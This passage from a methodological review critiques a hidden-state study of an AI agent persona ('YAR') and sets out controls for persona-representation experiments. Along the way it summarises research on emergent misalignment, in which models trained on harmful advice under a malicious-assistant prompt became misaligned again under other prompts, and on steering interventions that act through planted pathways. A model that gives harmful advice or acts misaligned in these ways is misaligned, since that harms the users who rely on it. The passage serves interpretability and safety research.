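Layout therefore explains a minority of the separation. The rest may reflect shared wording rather than identity, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the names, the facts about the user and most of the technical vocabulary, while the control documents have none of these. Vasilenko did not run a text-only baseline, so the study cannot show how much of the clustering is already present in the words. The simplest baseline would apply the same analysis to averaged token embeddings. This would need no extra run of the model, because the setting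 Vasilenko used to extract hidden states also returns the token embeddings.

As noted earlier, the main comparison leaves out the distances among the seven controls. If YAR is an ordinary agent, it should be about as far from the controls as they are from one another. The appendix makes it possible to estimate the missing distances at layer 24, because it gives the cosine distance between the average YAR vector and the average control vector: 0.0105 in Llama and 0.0044 in Gemma. For nearly parallel vectors of similar length, cosine distance behaves like a squared distance, so

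$$D_{\text{centres}} \approx D_{\text{YAR–control}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\,D_{\text{YAR}} + \tfrac{6}{7}\,D_{\text{control}}\right).$$

The fractions adjust for the zero distance between each document and itself. Solving for the last term gives a mean distance among the controls of about 0.020 in Llama and 0.0045 in Gemma.

In Llama, the YAR documents are 0.0221 from the controls, only about a tenth farther than the controls are from one another. By this measure, YAR looks like one more agent. In Gemma, the corresponding distances are 0.0075 and 0.0045, so the controls form a group that excludes YAR. YAR's identity might be responsible, but so might something the controls share, such as a writing style or the fact that most of them advise a client. Headings are an unlikely explanation, since the three documents with YAR's headings were almost as far from YAR as the original controls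 were.

### Paraphrases of another agent

Vasilenko's most informative control tested whether any document would cluster with its own paraphrases. Seven paraphrases of the document for Sigma, a financial analyst, did cluster. Vasilenko accepts that paraphrase clustering is a general property of language models, which removes much of the support for the original interpretation.

A narrower claim remains, which is that the YAR documents were closer together than the Sigma documents at every layer of both models (d between 0.46 and 0.88). Vasilenko attributes this to YAR's longer and more elaborate specification.

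| Model | Layer | Distance between YAR documents | Distance between Sigma documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0120 | 1.13 |
| Llama | 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0144 | 1.19 |
| Llama | 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0084 | 1.20 |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0042 | 1.20 |
| Gemma | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0040 | 1.25 |
| Gemma | 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0041 | 1.52 |

Sigma's document has 146 words, about a quarter as many as YAR's. If random variation between tokens were the only source of distance, the formula derived by Mitra and Kumar implies that the Sigma documents would be about four times as far apart as the YAR documents. The observed ratios are much smaller, so most of the distance must come from something that averaging does not remove, such as real differences between paraphrases. But length needs to affect only a small part of the distance to produce these ratios. If x is the share of YAR's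 distance that shrinks in proportion to length, the expected ratio is

$$1 + x\left(\frac{609}{146} - 1\right) \approx 1 + 3.2x.$$

An x of 4% gives the smallest ratio in the table and an x of 16% gives the largest. Length alone could therefore explain why Sigma's cluster is looser. The comparison also involves only one YAR and one Sigma, and any two agents will differ somewhat.

Sigma's word count also conflicts with Vasilenko's statement that all the control documents are within 15% of the original's 1,631 tokens. Sigma is the first of the seven control agents, and a 146-word document would have perhaps 400 tokens. The paraphrases may have come from a shorter version of Sigma's document. If the main experiment also used the short version, at least one control there was not matched for length.

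### Comparisons between short and long texts

Two further experiments compare texts of very different lengths, which makes the first token a serious concern. Llama and Gemma normally receive a special start token before the text, and the published averaging formula begins at the first position. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the start token has massive activations in Llama 3 8B wherever it is placed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this model cancels such activations only in its last block, so they should be present at layers 8, 16 and 24. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also reports them in Gemma 2 9B when the start token is included.

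The main comparison is fairly safe because the start token has about the same weight in every document of similar length. Its weight is much greater in a short prompt. Suppose its vector is 100 times as long as the average of the other tokens' vectors and at right angles to it. The average for a 10-token prompt would then be at a cosine distance of 0.85 from the average for a 1,631-token document, even if the other tokens had the same average in both texts.

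One of the experiments tested whether a description of YAR moves the model towards the YAR cluster. At layer 24 of Llama, the distance from the cluster's centre was 0.762 for a neutral prompt, 0.268 for a preprint about YAR, and 0.006 for the identity document. Vasilenko calculates that the preprint moves the model 65% of the way from the neutral prompt to the identity document. The comparison text, a paper on protein folding, moves it 55% of the way. In Gemma, the figures are 74% and 58%. Most of the apparent movement towards YAR therefore comes from processing a long text of any kind, perhaps because a long text reduces the weight of the start token.

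The preprint about YAR was still closer to YAR than the protein paper was at every layer. That is unsurprising, since the preprint discusses the agent and uses its vocabulary. A preprint about a different agent would be a better comparison. The protein paper is also three times as long, and the length formula suggests that longer texts move closer to YAR, which would make the test conservative. Vasilenko also calls the test conservative, but on the grounds that the extra length should dilute the protein paper and move it away from YAR. That effect would favour the hypothesis.

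The other experiment used a five-sentence, 88-word summary of the identity document. At layer 8 of Llama, the summary was 0.248 from the centre of the YAR cluster, while 30 random excerpts of similar length averaged 0.583, with a standard deviation of 0.034. The summary was closer than all 30 excerpts in both models. Because the lengths were matched, this is evidence against length as a full explanation. But a summary touches on every part of the document, while an excerpt comes from one place, so the summary's average activation should be closer to the centre for that reason alone.

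An earlier random excerpt had a distance of 0.198, closer than the summary. Vasilenko dismisses it as unrepresentative, but its distance is 11 standard deviations below the mean of the 30 later excerpts, which is too far for a chance draw from the same distribution. It was probably prepared differently, for example with a different number of tokens. Until the cause is known, the perfect score against the later excerpts is hard to interpret.

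### The last token and the model's behaviour

When Vasilenko used the hidden state of the last token instead of an average, the effect disappeared and none of the comparisons was significant. At layer 8 of Llama, the mean distance was 0.234 between YAR documents and 0.238 from YAR to control documents. With documents cut to 512 tokens, these distances were 0.761 and 0.747.

Vasilenko's explanation is that the last token mainly reflects what is likely to come next, while the identity is spread across the document. This is plausible, and it would explain why the distances tripled when the documents were cut at 512 tokens. The complete documents probably end in similar ways, whereas the truncated ones end on arbitrary words. Truncation was a poor test of whether noise from a long text had hidden the effect, because it made the final tokens less comparable as well as removing the later text.

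The null result limits what we can conclude from the averages. An average over the document includes the hidden state of every word, so two texts with similar words will have similar averages even if the model has no overall representation of the agent. The hidden state at the last token can depend on the entire document, and the model starts its response from there. If the document put the model into a distinct state that governs its behaviour, some trace of it should be detectable there or in the response. A more suitable test would put the same question after every document and compare hidden states from the question onward.

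Vasilenko tested for an effect on behaviour in an experiment labelled exploratory. The experiment subtracted the average control vector from the average YAR vector and added the resulting direction to Llama's activations at layer 24, with no identity document in the prompt. Llama's answers to five questions were each scored on five yes-or-no criteria, for a maximum of 25 points. Llama scored 7 without the direction, 9 with it at the weakest of four strengths, and 10 with the full identity document instead. At the two highest strengths, it scored below 7.

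The two-point gain matches the change on one criterion, continuity of memory, which rose from three answers out of five to all five. The experiment did not compare the direction with random ones, and the best of four strengths will look better than it is. In Gemma, the identity document lowered the score, apparently because the model's prompt format has no place for system instructions, so Vasilenko treated those results as uninterpretable. The experiment does not establish whether the direction has any specific effect on behaviour.

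### What survives

The basic observation holds up well. In two models and at three layers chosen in advance, the average hidden states of eight versions of one document are closer to one another than to those of other agents' documents. Layout accounts for up to about a third of the difference. Length is an unlikely cause because the documents are similar in length, if Vasilenko's length check is correct. An exact test would probably give a p-value near 0.00016, which is convincing even though it is about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the smallest published p-value.

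The evidence does not show that the cluster reflects an identity rather than a topic and its vocabulary, or that YAR's document has an unusual effect on the model. The paraphrases of Sigma and the estimated distances among the controls in Llama both suggest that the document affects the model much as any other would.

Some of these doubts would be easy to resolve. Vasilenko has published the computed activations, which could be used to run the exact permutation test and calculate the true distances among the controls. The main experiment took about 87 seconds on Llama and 13 on Gemma, so adding the token-embedding baseline would take little time. Most of the work would be writing several full-length paraphrases for each of the other agents, so that YAR could be compared with seven clusters instead of seven single points.

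## How should a convincing study be designed?

The claim "being addressed as a persona changes the model's internal state" is too easy to confirm, because almost any change to a prompt changes the hidden states. A study needs a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. One example is that telling a model to be a character shifts its hidden states on later text in a consistent direction, and shifts them more than describing the same character does.

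### Building the comparison

To test this, the researcher can write four prompts for each character, crossing the property with layout:

| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| **Addressed** | "You are Ines, a retired ship's engineer who dislikes shortcuts." | "You are:" followed by the same facts as bullet points |
| **Described** | "You will read about Ines, a retired ship's engineer who dislikes shortcuts." | "You will read about:" followed by the same bullet points |

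All four prompts contain the same name, the same facts and the word "you", so most of the vocabulary cannot separate the conditions. The experimental unit is the character, because the four prompts about Ines are not independent.

The researcher might write prompts for 40 characters, use 20 to find the direction and keep the other 20 for the test. The wording also needs to differ between the two sets. If the first 20 use "You are", the test prompts can use "Your name is" or "Answer as". Otherwise the direction could pass the test by detecting only the words "You are".

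Prompts written by a language model need extra care. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) had a model write short stories about emotions. The model tended to name the main character Maya in joyful stories and Marcus in angry ones, so they made a list of 100 names and spread them evenly across the emotions so that the emotion could not be inferred from the name.

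Nadaf's work on emergent misalignment suggests a way to keep the measured text constant across conditions. The model answered each question once under a neutral prompt, then processed that same answer twice, once after a prompt that presented the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that presented the speaker as careful. Nadaf verified that the answer's tokens were identical both times and averaged the hidden states over those tokens only. A difference between the averages therefore cannot come from the wording or length of the answer, though it can still come from the wording or length of the preceding prompt.

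In the persona study, the direction is the average difference between addressed and described prompts for the first 20 characters. If s is a prompt's position along that direction, the score for each test character is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(s_{\text{addressed, prose}} - s_{\text{described, prose}}) + (s_{\text{addressed, list}} - s_{\text{described, list}})\bigr].$$

The effect of layout cancels within each pair of parentheses. The researcher should also report the two differences separately, because an effect that appears only in prose is a narrower finding.

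A further control makes the same change of wording without offering a character to adopt, as in "You are in a harbour" and "You will read about a harbour". *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) shows why this matters. In one of its tests, adding any of the persona texts reversed a model's choice. The study had no meaningless prefix of the same length, punctuation and position, so it could not determine whether the persona or the extra text alone was responsible.

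### Deciding what would count against the claim

Before running the test, the researcher should fix the layer, the tokens to average and the distance measure. If earlier work doesn't suggest a layer, the researcher can use the first 20 characters to choose one. The researcher should also decide in advance the smallest shift that would matter, perhaps a tenth of the typical distance between two characters.

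It would then count against the claim if the 95% interval for the average D lay entirely below the smallest shift that matters, or if the harbour prompts produced as large a shift as the character prompts. An interval that included both zero and large shifts would be inconclusive, because the study would have been too small.

Nadaf set a threshold like this to test whether the persona directions were really directions for writing style. If they were, the two sets of directions would overlap almost completely and score near 1. Nadaf required in advance that the score be below 0.30, and it was 0.182. Two random sets would score about 0.0016, so some stylistic component remains.

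An earlier version of that comparison used a single pair of styles, formal and casual, in every subject area, which made style look more consistent across subjects than it was. Nadaf replaced that pair with 12, to match the 12 pairs of persona descriptions. Control conditions need as much variety as the condition under study.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the study compares n addressed prompts with n unrelated described prompts and averages T tokens for each. If a is the variance between prompts and b is the variance between tokens within a prompt, the standard error of the difference is

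$$SE = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{a}{n} + \frac{b}{nT}\right)}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same split for benchmark scores, with questions in place of prompts and repeated answers in place of tokens. Both versions show when more measurements of the same unit stop helping. With a = 0.01 and b = 1, the results are:

| Prompts per condition | Tokens per prompt | Standard error |
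|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,600 | 0.055 |
| 7 | 3,200 | 0.054 |
| 14 | 1,600 | 0.039 |
| 14 | 100 | 0.053 |

Doubling the tokens per prompt barely changes the standard error, while doubling the prompts cuts it by 29%. Fourteen prompts of 100 tokens give a slightly smaller error than seven prompts of 1,600 tokens and use an eighth as much text. Because tokens within a prompt are correlated, the b/T term shrinks more slowly than the formula implies, but the limit set by a/n stays the same.

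The standard error also determines how small a difference the study can detect. With seven prompts of 1,600 tokens per condition, a t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.17. Detecting a difference of 0.10 with the same reliability takes about 18 prompts per condition. The researcher can estimate a and b from a small pilot.

Using the same characters in both conditions helps more than adding tokens. If the two prompts for a character have underlying averages with correlation ρ, the standard error becomes

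$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left[a(1-\rho) + \frac{b}{T}\right]}.$$

With ρ = 0.8, seven characters and 1,600 tokens, the standard error is 0.027, half the unpaired value. Twenty test characters with 500 tokens each would give 0.020, enough to detect a shift of about 0.06. Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, but Miller's worked example understates the gain. The example gives a reduction of one third, while under the formula a correlation of 0.5 between equally variable scores halves the variance.

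The analysis should suit the number of units. Clustered standard errors, which allow for related observations, tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and puts the false-positive rate at 8–12%, instead of 5%, with 11 to 20 clusters. With 20 characters, it is safer to use a t-test on the 20 values of D or a permutation test that flips their signs.

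### What behaviour adds

A reliable shift would show that the model's hidden states reflect how the prompt addresses it, but the model's behavior might not change. To link the shift to behavior, the researcher can test whether prompts that cause a larger shift also lead to more in-character answers.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri et al., 2026) is a study of this kind. Inoculation prompting is a way to limit emergent misalignment. When training a model on harmful examples, the developer adds a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model then behaves much better without that prompt, but some other prompts bring the bad behaviour back. The study aimed to predict which ones.

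They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of bad advice, always with the malicious-assistant prompt. They then tested each model under 18 system prompts, which ranged from "You give risky advice" to "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant." For each system prompt, the model answered eight questions 50 times, and a language model judged the answers. In the smaller model, the misalignment rate averaged 1.2% with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the malicious-assistant prompt.

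They measured activations on a separate set of questions, so an unusual question could not influence both measurements. They took the hidden state at the last token before the answer and measured its cosine similarity to the average hidden state of the training examples. For comparison, they used BGE sentence embeddings to measure how similar each system prompt's text was to the malicious-assistant prompt.

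In a second experiment with the same design, models learned to answer in capital letters under the prompt "You always capitalize your responses" and were then tested under 20 system prompts to see when the capitals returned. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and capitalization.

| Behaviour | Model | Hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
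| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This is better evidence than a cluster plot because the activations predict something measured separately, and predict it better than a text-only baseline does. Using only the last token's activations also avoids the problems with averaging over prompts of different lengths.

The choice of layer weakens the comparison between hidden states and embeddings. Kwon and colleagues selected the layer with the highest observed correlation, separately for each model and behaviour. The 7B model has 28 layers, so its hidden-state result is the best of 28 correlations, while its embedding result is a single correlation. One caption describes the layer search as using held-out prompts, but the paper lists no separate set. Choosing the layer with nine of the prompts and testing it on the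 other nine would make the comparison fairer.

The correlations are also quite uncertain because they are based on only 18 prompts. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.89 runs from about 0.72 to 0.96, and the interval for 0.67 from about 0.30 to 0.87. The reported values are averages over five training sets, but all five use the same 18 prompts, so averaging narrows these intervals only a little. A bootstrap that resamples prompts and recalculates the difference between the two correlations would show how uncertain that difference is.

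The results for capital letters may reflect a weakness in the baseline more than a property of the activations. "Do not write in uppercase" has a similar subject to the training prompt but gives the opposite instruction, and sentence embeddings often handle negation poorly. A stronger text-only baseline would have a language model read each system prompt and predict how often the answer will be in capitals. Measuring similarity in the original model, before the harmful training, would also show whether the training created the relationship. Kwon and colleagues state that their results are correlational and do not establish that the hidden states cause the behaviour to return.

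### Swapping activations between prompts

To test whether a hidden state plays a causal role, a researcher can run the model on one prompt, replace that state with the one another prompt would have produced, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used a version of this test that also measures how complicated the change is.

They presented the same texts or images after two different prompts. For example, 1,920 short stories followed prompt A, "What topic is this text about?", and prompt B, "What emotion does this text express?" The stories combined eight topics with eight emotions in equal numbers, so topic could not predict emotion. For each story, Cheng and Kriegeskorte took the hidden state at the last prompt token under each prompt. They then looked for a single rule that converts the A states into the B states, and tried five kinds:

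| Kind of rule | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Translation | Add the same vector to every state |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | Also turn the whole set of states and resize it |
| Rotation with separate scaling | Also stretch each axis by a different amount |
| Affine map | Also mix the coordinates in any linear way |
| Small neural network | Also bend the space |

They fitted each rule on four fifths of the stories and tested it on the rest. For the causal test, they ran the model on a held-out story with prompt A, used the rule to convert the last-token state at one layer, and let the model continue from the converted state. If the rule captures the effect of prompt B, the model should name the story's emotion instead of its topic. For comparison, they also inserted the actual state from prompt B.

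Across six models and six datasets, translation accounted for the largest share of the change in activations and was enough to improve the answers. More flexible rules brought the answers closer to those under prompt B. Translation leaves the distances between stories unchanged, and the affine map was the first rule that nearly reproduced how the stories grouped under prompt B.

A difference-of-means direction defines a translation, which shifts every activation by the same vector, so a persona study that reports only such a direction can miss part of what a prompt does. But more flexible maps are harder to interpret. An affine map could learn to convert a story's emotion, as encoded in the activation under prompt A, into the form the model uses to answer. This would improve the answers whether or not prompt B works that way. A translation cannot do this because the vector it adds contains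 nothing specific to the story.

The size of the change in activations was also a poor guide to its relevance. The largest changes occurred when prompt A was an unrelated question such as "What is the capital of France?"

In the persona study, the researcher can take the average difference in hidden states between addressed and described prompts and add it to the hidden states for a new character. If this direction means "be the character described", adding it to the description of Ines should make the model answer as Ines, and adding it to a description of someone else should make the model answer as that person. A direction that pushes every answer towards the same nautical phrases would fail this test.

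### Why a successful intervention can mislead

Even if the intervention changes the answers as predicted, the model may not normally produce them that way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They compared each vector's effect with the effect of substituting hidden states from a prompt that demonstrates the task correctly. The substitution replaced the last token's hidden state at the chosen layer and every later one.

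| Change to the last token | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Real hidden states at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Real hidden state at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect, so the full-strength vectors did not work by recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer. Other meaningful directions of the same length as the full-strength vectors worked at least as well in Qwen, with effects of 0.61 to 0.67, but not in Llama. The results cover one task and one layer in each model, and the natural state may involve several tokens or layers at once.

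Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a position through a series of moves, then edited the hidden state that encoded part of the current position. The model applied the next move to the edited position 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

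Very different vectors can also have the same effect. If a small vector v changes the model's outputs by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix, then adding any vector u with Ju = 0 makes no difference to the outputs:

$$J(v + u) = Jv.$$

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of finding a direction for each of five traits. For sentiment in Llama, the two directions had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects on the text differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. That small difference is informative only if both directions clearly changed the text. The algebraic argument for non-identifiability holds even if they did not, so successful steering with one direction does not show that it is the model's own direction for the trait.

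An intervention can work through a part of the network that ordinary prompts never activate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push hidden states outside their natural range, and constructed cases where this activates a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models without changing their behaviour on the test prompts. They then used a method that searches for the most effective direction to replace. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the method's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range.

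Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% when the search had to avoid the main natural directions. Their check limits later neurons to the values they take in normal runs with the same answer and measures how much of the effect disappears. It can miss a pathway that keeps each neuron within its usual range but combines them in an unusual way.

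A direction that separates two conditions well may have the opposite effect from the one its label suggests. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added to the activations. A probe can therefore be right even if the intervention fails, but the failure rules out the simplest account of how the model uses the direction.

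### Pairing each explanation with a control

A paper can report its controls in a short table. For the persona study, it might look like this:

| Rival explanation | Control | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts differ in length | Match token counts and run a length-only placebo | Low |
| The prompts differ in layout | Write every character as both prose and a list | Moderate |
| The shift reflects vocabulary | Describe the same character and run text-only baselines | Moderate |
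| Any such change of wording has this effect | Use the harbour prompts | Low |
| The characters or wordings are unusual | Test new characters and new wordings | Moderate |
| A few coordinates or the first token dominate | Use ranks and leave out the first token | Low |
| The best layer was lucky | Fix the layer, or repeat the search in every shuffle | Low |
| The model does not use the difference | Score behaviour and add the direction at its natural size | High |
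| Any large push would change the answers | Add other directions of the same length | Moderate |

A claim about where in the network the persona appears needs one more control, because hidden states change from layer to layer for any text. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared the layer-by-layer changes in persona directions with those in hidden states from 1,000 general questions. In Llama, the persona directions changed sharply at layers where the general hidden states did not. In Qwen, the two patterns partly resembled each other.

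### What the checks cost

Many of these checks reuse stored activations and take a few lines of code. The design above needs 800 short runs of the model, assuming 40 characters, four prompts per character and perhaps five questions per prompt. Software can handle much of the statistical work. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, resamples whole clusters, corrects for multiple comparisons and estimates the required sample size. Writing varied prompts takes longer, and scoring behaviour is usually the largest expense. The misalignment experiment by Kwon and colleagues required 72,000 judged answers to cover 18 prompts, eight questions, 50 repeats, five training sets and two models.

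Other controls are easy to run but can remove a real effect, just as deleting top principal components or vocabulary-related directions can. If a persona works partly by making the model write longer answers, adjusting for answer length removes that part. Holding the answer's wording constant also keeps the model from expressing the persona in what it writes. A result that disappears after one of these steps is ambiguous, so the paper should report it both with and without that step.

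Interventions can also remove too much. When Nadaf removed the persona directions during training, this also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the model was supposed to learn, so Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had removed a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

An exploratory study does not need every control. A researcher who tests a dozen prompts and searches all layers can fairly report that these prompts produced different activations in this model, along with the size of the difference and the number of analyses in the search. They can also propose a direction and a layer for others to test. To claim that the direction represents persona, the study needs at least a test on new characters, a control for wording, and a layer chosen without the test data.
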